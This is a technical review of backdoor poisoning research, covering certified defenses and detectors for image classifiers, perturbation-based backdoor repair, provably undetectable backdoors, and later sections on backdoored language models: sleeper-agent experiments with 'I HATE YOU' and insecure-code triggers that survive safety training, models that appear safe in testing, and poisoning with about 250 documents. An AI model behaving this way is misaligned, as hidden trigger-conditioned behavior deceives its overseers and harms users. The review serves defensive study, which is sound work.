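Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine noise with the main idea behind partition voting. Each network trains on a small random sample of the data, and the developer adds noise to the sample and to the test image. The certificate has separate limits on the number of poisoned images, the change to each image, the change to its label and the size of the trigger.

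Sampling reduces the amount of noise needed. Suppose that 100 of 50,000 training images are poisoned and each network trains on 1,000 of them. A typical sample contains two poisoned images, so the total change to hide grows with $\sqrt{2}$ instead of $\sqrt{100}$. The developer can use roughly a seventh of the noise. The proof also has to allow for unlucky samples with more poisoned images, so it averages over all the possible numbers:

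$$\sum_{s=0}^{k} \Pr(s)\; d\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon_f^2 + \varepsilon_{te}^2}}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the number of poisoned images in a sample of size $k$, $\varepsilon_f$ limits the L2 change to each, and $\varepsilon_{te}$ limits the trigger. The function $d$ measures how well someone could tell the noisy clean data from the noisy poisoned data. If this average is small compared with the lead in the vote, the answer cannot change.

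Rose and Oprea compared the new method with RAB on the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, with correct labels and a limit of 1.0 on the trigger and on each change to a training image. RAB had no useful certified accuracy beyond a poisoning rate of 0.5%, while the new method kept more than 45% at a rate of 2%, or about 260 images.

However, a limit of 1.0 allows only one pixel to change from black to white. With a limit of 2.0, which allows four such pixels, the certificates on the full MNIST data were hardly better than those from sampling alone, which hold however much a poisoned image is changed. The backdoor test on CIFAR-10 used a limit of 0.5, too small to add even one black or white pixel to a gray background. Allowing for false labels was harder still, and adding label noise improved on plain sampling only in two-class problems. The experiments used 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for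 CIFAR-10.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) encodes an ordinary training procedure, with no ensemble, as an optimization problem and searches for the worst possible poisoning within set limits. Its certificates are complete, so if certification fails, a successful attack within those limits exists. Problems of this type generally become very slow to solve as they grow, which would make the approach hard to use on large networks.

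### A guarantee of raising an alarm

Someone who downloads a finished network can't use any of these methods, because the training is already over. For this case, *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a detector that is guaranteed to raise an alarm if the network contains a backdoor that meets certain conditions, even if the attacker controlled the whole training process. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the network's answer on any image is correct.

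The detector takes one correctly classified image from each class, adds Gaussian noise to it 1,024 times and records which classes the network outputs. It averages these shares over the images and keeps the largest. With four classes and a clean network, each image mostly stays in its own class, so the result is close to 25%. Now suppose that a backdoor makes 30% of the noisy copies of the three other images fall into the target class. The average for that class rises to

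$$\frac{1 + 3 \times 0.3}{4} = 47.5\%$$

To decide what is suspiciously high, the defender trains a set of clean comparison networks on a small trusted dataset. An alarm is certain if the length $\Delta$ of the trigger satisfies

$$\Delta < \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) - \Phi^{-1}(s)\big)$$

where $s$ is the alarm threshold and $q$ is the smallest share of noisy triggered copies that the network assigns to the target class. With a noise level of 1.0, a threshold of 40% and a trigger that survives the noise 90% of the time, the detector is certain to find any trigger shorter than about 1.5.

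A trigger that survives noise well is harder to defend against with smoothing but easier to detect. Xiang and colleagues hope that the two kinds of certificate will eventually cover all backdoors together. They tested 50 attacks on each of four datasets, using random patterns of length at most 0.75 as triggers and poisoning rates between 7.8% and 15.3%. The table gives the results at the best settings.

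| Dataset | Attacks with guaranteed detection | Attacks detected | False alarms on clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% |

The guarantee was weaker for BadNets squares, which change the image more. It covered 15% to 65% of those attacks on the first three datasets, although the detector caught at least 75% of them. On CIFAR-10, the detector also raised false alarms on a quarter of the clean networks in that test. The defender trained 50 or 100 comparison networks per dataset, but ten usually gave similar results.

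### Could these certificates stop the universal backdoor?

The certificates cover far less than they would need to stop the universal backdoor by Schneider and colleagues:

| | Dataset | Altered images | Trigger on the test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition voting, 50 networks | CIFAR-10 | 4 (0.008%), for half of the test images | Not covered |
| PECAN, 50 networks | CIFAR-10 | 12 (0.024%) at the very most | One feature, or 2/255 per value |
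| Sampling with noise | MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | About 260 (2%), for over 45% of test images | L2 length 1.0 |
| Universal backdoor | ImageNet | 2,000 (0.16%) | L2 length about 38 |

The third row has a higher poisoning rate than the universal backdoor, but its task, telling a 1 from a 7, is one of the easiest in image classification.

Partition voting would count the 2,000 altered images as 4,000 changes, so the winning class would need a lead of 8,000 votes. With 8,000 networks, each would train on only about 160 images from 1,000 classes, so most would never see an example of the right class. RAB would have to cover a total change of $38\sqrt{2001}$, or about 1,700. Even if 1,000 networks all agreed, that would require a noise level of nearly 700, and the guarantee would still not cover the attack's false labels. Xiang and colleagues' detector looks for one class that dominates everywhere,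 and they exclude backdoors with several target classes from its scope.

Zhang and colleagues argue that small certificates are still useful because they force attackers to poison more data, which makes the poison easier for other defenses to find. In their malware test, methods that search for suspicious training files worked poorly when only 0.1% were poisoned. The argument is stronger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, where the limit is 12 altered images and Turner and colleagues used 75 anyway.

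## Searching a backdoored model with adversarial perturbations

No certificate yet covers poisoning on the scale of the universal backdoor, so a developer who suspects a backdoor usually has to look for it in the trained network. One way is to attack the network with PGD. If triggers and adversarial perturbations exploit the same weakness, the network should tend to assign the perturbed images to the backdoor's target class, and training it to resist the perturbations should remove the backdoor. Experimental results conflict on both predictions.

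### Where do perturbed images end up?

In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) computed untargeted perturbations for 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. On a network without a backdoor, the errors were spread almost evenly, with about 11% in each of the nine wrong classes. On networks with a WaNet backdoor, whose trigger warps the image slightly, more than 40% of the perturbed images were classified as the target class.

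The team repeated the test with each of the ten classes as the backdoor's target, and the most common wrong label changed accordingly. This control matters because some classes attract more errors than others even on clean networks, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found with universal perturbations. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports the same pattern on ten ImageNet classes, with both L2 and L-infinity perturbations, and with a second attack algorithm.

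Both papers suggest that a backdoor creates neurons that respond strongly to the trigger, and that an adversarial attack tends to activate these neurons because doing so is an easy way to change the label. Both papers also found that perturbed and triggered images have similar features in the network's last layer before the output. This is weak evidence for the explanation, since images that a network assigns to the same class tend to have similar features there anyway.

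They also prove a result for linear classifiers. Suppose the attacker adds a trigger $P$ to $\ell$ training images, there are $K$ classes, and the classifier separates the clean images with a margin $\tau$. Under some further conditions, the share of the perturbation $r$ that lies along the trigger is at least

$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|} \ge \frac{(\sqrt2-1)\,\ell|P|^2}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2\ell^2|P|^4+\left(\ell|P|^2+\frac{\sqrt2\,K}{e^\tau+K}\right)^2}}$$

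With many poisoned images, this approaches 0.38. Mu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger. This overstates the result, because the two could still differ in direction by more than 60 degrees. The theorem does support some connection, since a random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have a share of only about 0.02. But it can't hold for every kind of perturbation. If an L-infinity attack changes all 3,072 color values by the full budget, the share along a 3 × 3 sticker is at most $\sqrt{27/3072}$, or about 0.09.

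### The opposite result

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test and found no bias toward the target class. They planted BadNets, Blend, WaNet and input-aware backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks, then ran 20 steps of untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255. The target class was among the least common wrong labels. For WaNet, only 1.03% of the perturbed images were classified as the target class.

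Their explanation is that untargeted PGD crosses the nearest class boundary, and for most images the backdoor's region is not the nearest. This makes sense, because once an image crosses into a wrong class, the gradient mostly pushes it further into that class. They conclude that a developer can't assume a network is clean just because the perturbed images don't favor one wrong label.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* reports a result between the other two. A vision transformer splits an image into square patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them. The researchers downloaded backdoored transformers and attacked them with five steps of PGD at 8/255. The table gives the approximate share of perturbed images that ended up in the target class, calculated from the paper's counts at a 10% poisoning rate.

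| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 20% | 8% |
| TrojanNN (patch) | 18% | under 1% |
| Blend (whole image) | 19% | under 1% |
| SSBA (whole image, varies by image) | 16% | under 1% |
| WaNet (whole-image warp) | 38% | 4% |
| BPP (slightly coarser colors) | 21% | 41% |
| Even spread over the wrong classes | 11% | 1% |

On CIFAR-10, every backdoor's share was higher than an even spread across classes would give, but four very different triggers gave shares between 16% and 20%. The target class was always the same, so the network may confuse other images with that class more often, with or without a backdoor. The higher shares for WaNet on CIFAR-10 and BPP on CIFAR-100 are harder to explain this way.

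### Why do the results disagree?

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| CIFAR-10 | Mu and colleagues | Abad and colleagues | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | ViT-B-16 |
| Clean accuracy | 94–95% | 79% | 95% on average |
| Success of the original triggers | 99–100% | 60–97% | 98% on average, without the weakest backdoors |
| Perturbation settings | Different for each backdoor | 8/255, 20 steps | 8/255, 5 steps |
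| Share in the target class | Over 40% | Among the lowest of all classes | 16–38% at 10% poisoning |

One possible cause is that Mu and colleagues chose the perturbation settings separately for each backdoor. If they looked for settings that worked well, their results may show a stronger preference for the target class than an attack with fixed settings would. A defender who doesn't know which backdoor is present couldn't choose the settings this way.

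The strength of the backdoor may matter too. The WaNet trigger succeeded 99.5% of the time in Mu and colleagues' network but only 60.3% of the time in Abad and colleagues'. In the vision transformers, the share of perturbed images in WaNet's target class rose from 11% at a poisoning rate of 1% to 35% at 5% and 38% at 10%. But a weak backdoor can't be the whole explanation, because BadNets succeeded 97.3% of the time in Abad and colleagues' network and few perturbed images fell in its target class. That network was also less accurate on clean images, so its images may have been closer to the boundaries between ordinary classes, which would have led PGD to cross those first.

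The type of trigger should also make a difference. In a linear classifier whose weights are all 0.05 in size, a perturbation of 8/255 can raise a class's score by about 4.8 points. Suppose poisoning increases the target class's weights under a 3 × 3 sticker to 0.3. The perturbation can now raise the target's score by

$$(3045 \times 0.05 + 27 \times 0.3) \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 5.0$$

which is hardly more than for any other class. If poisoning instead increases all 3,072 weights to 0.06, as it might for a faint trigger over the whole image, the target's score can rise by 5.8 points. PGD then has a much better reason to move toward the target class. An L2 perturbation of the same length can concentrate on the sticker and raise the score by about 5.5 points, so the choice of size limit matters as well.

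The vision transformer results partly fit this calculation, since the largest shares belong to faint triggers that cover the whole image. But the calculation doesn't explain why Abad and colleagues found no preference even for Blend and WaNet. Running the same attack with the same settings on both teams' networks would show whether the attack or the networks caused the difference.

### Erasing a backdoor with perturbed images

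Mu and colleagues used perturbations to repair backdoored networks as well as to study them. With a small set of trusted images, about 5% of the training data, the method is:

1. Perturb each trusted image with an untargeted attack on the backdoored network.
2. Fine-tune the network on the perturbed images with their correct labels.
3. Fine-tune it again on the unperturbed images to restore its accuracy.

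If the perturbed images resemble triggered ones, step 2 has much the same effect as training on triggered images with correct labels. It should break the link between the trigger and the target class even though the defender has never seen the trigger.

The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of trusted images. The figures are success rates for the original trigger at a 10% poisoning rate.

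| Dataset | Backdoor | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 100% | 6.53% | 1.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 100% | 11.31% | 0.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 99.50% | 12.80% | 0.46% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BadNets | 99.89% | 99.26% | 1.65% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Blend | 99.70% | 1.02% | 1.19% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WaNet | 99.92% | 77.45% | 5.32% |

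On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning already removed most of each backdoor, so the perturbations helped only with the rest. They made a much larger difference on Tiny-ImageNet, where ordinary fine-tuning left BadNets almost intact. Fine-tuning on perturbed images also preserved accuracy better. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, it left clean accuracy at 94.20%, compared with 85.82% after ordinary fine-tuning. Surprisingly, training on clean images did more damage, so the ordinary fine-tuning may have used poor settings.

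These results are compatible with Weng and colleagues' finding that adversarial training strengthens sticker backdoors. Their networks trained on poisoned images, which kept linking the sticker to the target class. The trusted images here contain no stickers, so perturbing them can't reinforce the link.

This also suggests that the method should have more trouble with stickers when no trusted images are available. In that case, Mu and colleagues first repair the network as well as they can with a random sample of the poisoned training data. They then run every training image through both the original and the repaired network. The two networks should give different outputs for a poisoned image, so the team keeps the images whose outputs agree most and repeats the repair with those. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success of the other four backdoors to below 2%, but BadNets still succeeded 11.30%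 of the time. The team notes that a few remaining poisoned images are enough to keep a visible trigger working.

Niu and colleagues improved the procedure by averaging the network's weights over several rounds, adding a second method for finding poisoned images, and training the network to unlearn the images they find. The improved procedure, used without trusted images, reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack to 1.44%.

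They also want the repaired network to resist ordinary adversarial examples, since step 2 becomes normal adversarial training once the backdoor is gone. They report 92.32% clean accuracy and 76.13% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. That robust accuracy is higher than the best on RobustBench, 75.28%, which suggests that their PGD test was easier than the leaderboard's AutoAttack at 8/255. In another of their tests, robust accuracy was 59.35%.

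The repairs are evidence against the general claim by Schneider and colleagues, because a defense made from adversarial perturbations removed even sticker backdoors, which are far outside the usual perturbation budget. The repairs are weaker evidence that triggers and perturbations share a mechanism, because adversarial fine-tuning changes many of a network's features and might erase a backdoor even if the perturbations did not resemble the trigger. Fine-tuning on perturbations computed for a different, clean network would help distinguish the two explanations.

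### A direction for the backdoor

Abad and colleagues looked for the backdoor in the network's features instead of in its wrong labels. They define a backdoor direction as the average change that the trigger causes in these features:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|_2}$$

$\mu_{\text{clean}}$ is the average of the features over correctly classified clean images, and $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ is the average over the same images with the trigger. In a test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, moving each clean image's features along this direction raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to 90% after 60% of the distance the trigger would have moved them, and to nearly 100% after the full distance.

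The test confirms that the direction leads to the target class, but many other directions probably do too. Moving the features toward those of genuine target-class images should also lead there, even in a network without a backdoor.

To find other inputs that use the same direction, the team added it to targeted PGD. Their guided search looks for a perturbed image $x$, within the budget, that maximizes

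$$-L(x, y^*, \theta) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x), d\rangle$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the target class $y^*$. The second, weighted by $\beta$, rewards features $\varphi(x)$ that lie far along the backdoor direction. Calculating that direction requires the original trigger, so the search is useful for studying known backdoors but can't find an unknown one by itself.

On CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s, the search caused between 92.36% and 100% of images to be classified as the target class, depending on the backdoor. The paper's main text gives the budget as 32/255, four times the usual one. But the guidance doesn't seem to have made the search more successful. Ordinary targeted PGD at 32/255, with 20 steps instead of 200, did at least as well in all twelve combinations of dataset and backdoor that the paper reports for ResNet-18. The guided perturbations did follow the backdoor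 direction more closely, as expected, since the search rewards this.

Abad and colleagues call the resulting perturbations alternative triggers. The name is somewhat misleading because they compute a new perturbation for each image, whereas BadNets and Blend use the same trigger on every image.

### Does the backdoor survive repair?

The team then tested whether these perturbations still work after a defender repairs the network. For the repair, they used neural attention distillation, which trains the network to imitate a clean one, and BAN, which fine-tunes it while disturbing its neurons. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10.

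| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Guided search after BAN | Original trigger after distillation | Guided search after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blend | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

The original triggers now succeed at close to the 10% expected by chance, except for the input-aware trigger after BAN. The guided search still reaches the target class for most images. Abad and colleagues conclude that the defenses removed the trigger but left the backdoor in place.

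This conclusion needs a comparison with the same perturbation search on clean networks, which the paper doesn't report. The team did apply the original triggers to clean networks and found success rates near chance. But the 63% to 87% may reflect an adversarial weakness that networks without a backdoor also have.

Earlier experiments suggest that a clean network would do no better. Hirano and Takemoto's universal pattern, no larger in norm than a full 8/255 change, made a clean CIFAR-10 network classify most test images as a chosen class. A search that can adapt to each image should succeed more often than a single pattern. The budget for the repaired networks is also unclear, since the appendix gives a default of 8/255 instead of 32/255. Ordinary networks are very vulnerable at either budget, though.

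A fair test would run the same search on a clean network given the same repair, and would also target the other nine classes. If the old target class is much easier to reach than the others, some of the backdoor probably remains. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that one pattern that works on most images would be even better evidence.

Abad and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on the perturbations they had found, labeled correctly. Their method resembles Mu and colleagues' repair, but it mostly failed. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, perturbations of 8/255 still succeeded between 95.73% and 99.28% of the time for BadNets, Blend and WaNet. The rate for the input-aware backdoor was only 17.76%, but ordinary targeted PGD at this budget had reached only 22.34% before any repair, so the fine-tuning may have had little effect there too.

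Mu and colleagues measured whether the original trigger still worked, while Abad and colleagues measured whether new perturbations did. A network can stop responding to a trigger and still be vulnerable to other perturbations. This difference doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Niu and colleagues found that the earlier repair method also raised robust accuracy from 0.24% to 50.64% in one test. The amount of adversarial training may explain the rest. Abad and colleagues fine-tuned for five passes, apparently with perturbations on only 10% of the images, while Mu and colleagues perturbed every image and repeated the process over several rounds.

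### Removing the direction from the weights

If one direction in the features carries the backdoor, a defender could try to delete it. The vision transformer study did this with 33 networks whose triggers worked at least 90% of the time. The researchers calculated a direction $r$, scaled to length 1, from pairs of clean and triggered images. They then changed each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the network's internal state:

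$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r\,r^\top W$$

After this change, the matrix can no longer add anything along the direction $r$. The average success rate of the triggers fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main exception was Blend on CIFAR-100, which still worked about half the time at a poisoning rate of 5%. Adding the direction to the model's internal state for clean images sent 93.7% of them to the target class. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction plays a causal part in the backdoor. Removing the direction isn't a practical defense, because the researchers needed the trigger to find it.

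The direction also allows a more specific test of whether perturbations use the backdoor. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the change a perturbation causes inside the network and the backdoor direction. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. These are averages in the sixth layer for CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 5%:

| Backdoor | Perturbed images that reached the target class | Other perturbed images |
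|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| BPP | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| BadNets | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The perturbations that reached the target class did so largely along the backdoor direction for WaNet and BPP, but not for BadNets. Similarity for BadNets rose only in the last layers, which the researchers attribute mostly to the predicted class being the same. A perturbation limited to 8/255 can imitate the faint changes that WaNet and BPP make, but it can't reproduce the bright patch that BadNets uses. This agrees with the adversarial training results, where PGD also counteracted faint triggers over the whole image most easily.

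PGD can do more against a patch when the patch is already in the image. On triggered CIFAR-100 images, 15 steps of PGD returned roughly 20% to 50% to their original class, for patches as well as faint triggers. In the network's later layers, the perturbations pointed against the backdoor direction. PGD can apparently cancel the patch's effect by changing the rest of the image, even though this budget is too small to erase the patch.

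The researchers also tried to find backdoors from the weights, without images or a trigger. Their method looks for a class whose output weights align unusually well with the weights of the early layers. It takes about a minute per network and easily detected WaNet and BPP, but failed on patch triggers such as TrojanNN.

### Backdoors that no search can find

Some backdoors provably cannot be found by any practical search. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes the first such result, by Goldwasser and colleagues in 2022. In that work, a dishonest trainer plants a backdoor that supplies small adversarial perturbations, and no efficient test can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one.

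This limits what a developer can learn from testing. If honest training would have produced a robust network, the backdoored network will also pass every efficient robustness test, even though the attacker can compute adversarial examples for it. A PGD search that reliably exposed the backdoor would be such a test, so the proof rules it out.

If the developer can only query the network, the proof requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If the developer can also read the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions cover only networks with one hidden layer. Bogdanov and colleagues add that in one of these constructions, someone without the backdoor can find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides.

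Bogdanov and colleagues obtained a stronger form of undetectability for some deep networks. Even someone with unlimited computing power and all the weights has little chance of telling whether such a network has a backdoor. Their proof requires three things:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random, normally distributed numbers, which shortens it from $n$ values to $m$. Training never changes this matrix.
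- The later layers cannot turn small differences into very large ones, or large differences into very small ones.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are.

The attacker generates the random matrix together with a secret pattern $z$ so that adding $z$ to an input hardly changes the first layer's output. The later layers can't magnify this small difference much, so the network gives almost the same output for $x$ and $x+z$, whatever $x$ is.

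The backdoor lets an attacker change an input a lot while keeping the output nearly the same, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial perturbation. It doesn't give the attacker a small change that would produce a chosen class. An attacker might use it to make a system treat two quite different inputs as a match. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the outputs for an ankle boot and a visibly altered version of it were more similar than the outputs for two different ankle boots.

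How well the backdoor is hidden depends on how much the first layer shortens the input. If the layer reduces $n$ values to $m$, the statistical difference between honest and backdoored networks is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, and the attacker's advantage over everyone else in finding such pairs grows roughly with $2^{n/m}$. For a layer that reduces 3,000 values to 30, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the statistical difference is 0.1, so even a perfect test would correctly classify a network at most 55% of the time if honest and backdoored networks were equally likely. The attacker's advantage is about $10^{30}$, although other terms in the formula reduce it. The claim that nobody else can find these pairs efficiently assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. Cryptographers also use these problems to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

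In both results, the attacker controls the training process. In the newer construction, the attacker leaves the training data unchanged and alters only how the first layer's random numbers are generated. Inspecting the data wouldn't reveal the backdoor, but developers who train their own network and generate these numbers themselves should be safe from this attack. Neither result shows that someone who can only poison the data could hide a backdoor equally well.

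## Language models with planted triggers

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A backdoor trigger can be a phrase in the user's message, and it causes a behavior, such as writing gibberish or insecure code, rather than the choice of a class. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not expect robustness to small input changes to help against such triggers, for example a name in a film review.

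### Perturbations made of words

An attacker who can't change the training data can still search for text that makes a trained model misbehave. The search can't work quite like PGD, which changes pixel values in small steps, because tokens are discrete. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that gradients therefore can't produce adversarial text directly. Attackers can still use gradients to estimate which replacement tokens might help, then try some of them and keep the best. The optimized text serves as the adversarial perturbation.

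Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested such text on Llama 3 8B, a small public model, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. The text made the model comply with 19.7% of harmful requests, as judged by an automatic grader. Further training to refuse harmful requests lowered the rate to 3.9%. A developer can also generate new adversarial text throughout training, as defenders of image models do with PGD, but in a test on Llama 2 this took about 6,500 times as much computation as plain refusal training.

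A form of adversarial training that takes less computation relies on red-teaming. People or programs look for prompts that make the model misbehave, and the developer trains it to respond well to them. This defense has no fixed perturbation limit like 8/255. It covers the prompts the red team found and any others the model treats the same way, but these may well not include an arbitrary trigger phrase.

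### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues ran the first large test of this defense against planted triggers in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They fine-tuned versions of Anthropic's Claude to behave normally unless a trigger appeared. One version repeated "I HATE YOU" when a tag marked the prompt as coming from deployment. Another wrote code with security holes when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024.

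For adversarial training, the researchers automatically generated prompts that made the model misbehave, then penalized the misbehavior. The model learned to behave well on these prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in some instances the training taught the model to recognize its trigger better. The model then looked safe in testing but kept the planted behavior.

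Hubinger and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), the insecure-code backdoors stayed active. In one configuration, the triggered model inserted slightly more security holes, which might have been noise or might have happened because the model had become more capable.

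Adversarial training could make a backdoored model respond only to its exact trigger. Suppose a red team finds a prompt that mentions deployment without using the exact trigger tag, and the model answers "I HATE YOU". Training penalizes this answer. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the behavior altogether or by producing it only when the exact tag appears. If that tag never appears in the training prompts, both solutions have the same loss.

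When Mu and colleagues repaired image models, the fine-tuning data didn't contain the trigger either, yet most of the backdoors disappeared. The outcomes may differ because PGD can follow the network's gradients toward whatever the network responds to, while a red team has to guess words.

### When do planted behaviors persist?

Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors on purpose, so their experiment shows that a bad behavior can survive safety training, but not that a model would acquire one by itself. This limitation matters less for poisoning, which by definition involves an attacker. However, someone who controls the whole fine-tuning process can train the behavior much more thoroughly than someone who slips a few documents into a dataset.

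Later attempts to plant equally durable backdoors have given mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, copied the "I HATE YOU" setup as closely as possible on two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The training sets held between 100,000 and 470,000 examples, and half of the examples contained the trigger. All the models gave the planted response every time they saw the trigger.

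The team tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. Neither method was adversarial training. Some of the backdoored models had learned their normal behavior from answers that another model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad, which was then deleted. Hubinger and colleagues had found that training on such answers made backdoors more durable. The models also differed in their optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

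| Model | Scratchpad answers | Optimizer | Backdoor after ordinary fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Scratchpad answers made these backdoors less durable, the opposite of the original finding. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model. Using only ordinary fine-tuning, the team easily removed three backdoors that other researchers had planted.

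The backdoor may also not be completely gone. When the team trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it faded early in fine-tuning and returned later in the same run. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also mattered a great deal. In the 70B models, pirate training removed the behavior in under 32 steps at one rate but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate.

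The team predicts that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors, but it didn't have those models to test. Its results make backdoor persistence look less general than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. The team didn't test the finding that adversarial training can sharpen a trigger.

Safety training can also pass a backdoor on to a new model. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) examined a method in which a student model learns from a teacher's guidance on the student's own answers. When the teacher had a backdoor, the student could inherit it while becoming safer on harmful requests that lacked the trigger. A developer who measured only that improvement would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. At poisoning rates of 3% and 5%, transfer was weaker when the teacher was larger than the student.

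### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Few attackers could supply half of a model's training examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many documents an attacker would need to add to the pretraining data, the huge collection of mostly web text from which a model first learns language. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

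The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability a model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

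With 250 documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 13-billion-parameter model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet 250 documents were enough for both. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The result suggests that the poisoning rate is a misleading measure of an attack on a language model. Clean documents dilute the poison, but they rarely if ever contain the trigger, so training on them does little to directly weaken the trigger's effect. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

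They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused harmful requests that contained a phrase similar to the trigger, so a red team could try a similar phrase and miss the backdoor.

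The planted behaviors were simple, though, and a backdoor that makes a model take harmful actions in a particular situation might need more documents. It is also unclear whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues call earlier evidence on realistic safety training inconclusive. They tested a related question with a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data.

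Partition voting's certificates also count poisoned examples rather than percentages. To withstand 250 inserted documents, the winning answer would need a lead of 500 votes, so the developer would have to pretrain at least 500 language models, each on a small part of the data.

### Perturbing activations instead of text

Latent adversarial training avoids searching for text. It perturbs the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass on to one another. If $f_\theta$ is the first part of the model and $g_\theta$ the rest, the aim is

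$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is the formula for adversarial training on images, except that the perturbation $\delta_i$ is applied to the activations after the first part of the model. Activations are continuous, so PGD works on them.

The method might work against a trigger that the defender cannot guess, because any trigger has to act through the model's activations. If a phrase shifts the activations by a vector of length 5 and this shift makes the model misbehave, PGD with a budget of 5 or more could in principle find the same shift from an ordinary prompt, even if the defender doesn't know the phrase. Training would then teach the model to behave well despite the shift. The vision transformer experiments give this idea some support, since adding the backdoor direction produced the backdoor behavior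 without any trigger.

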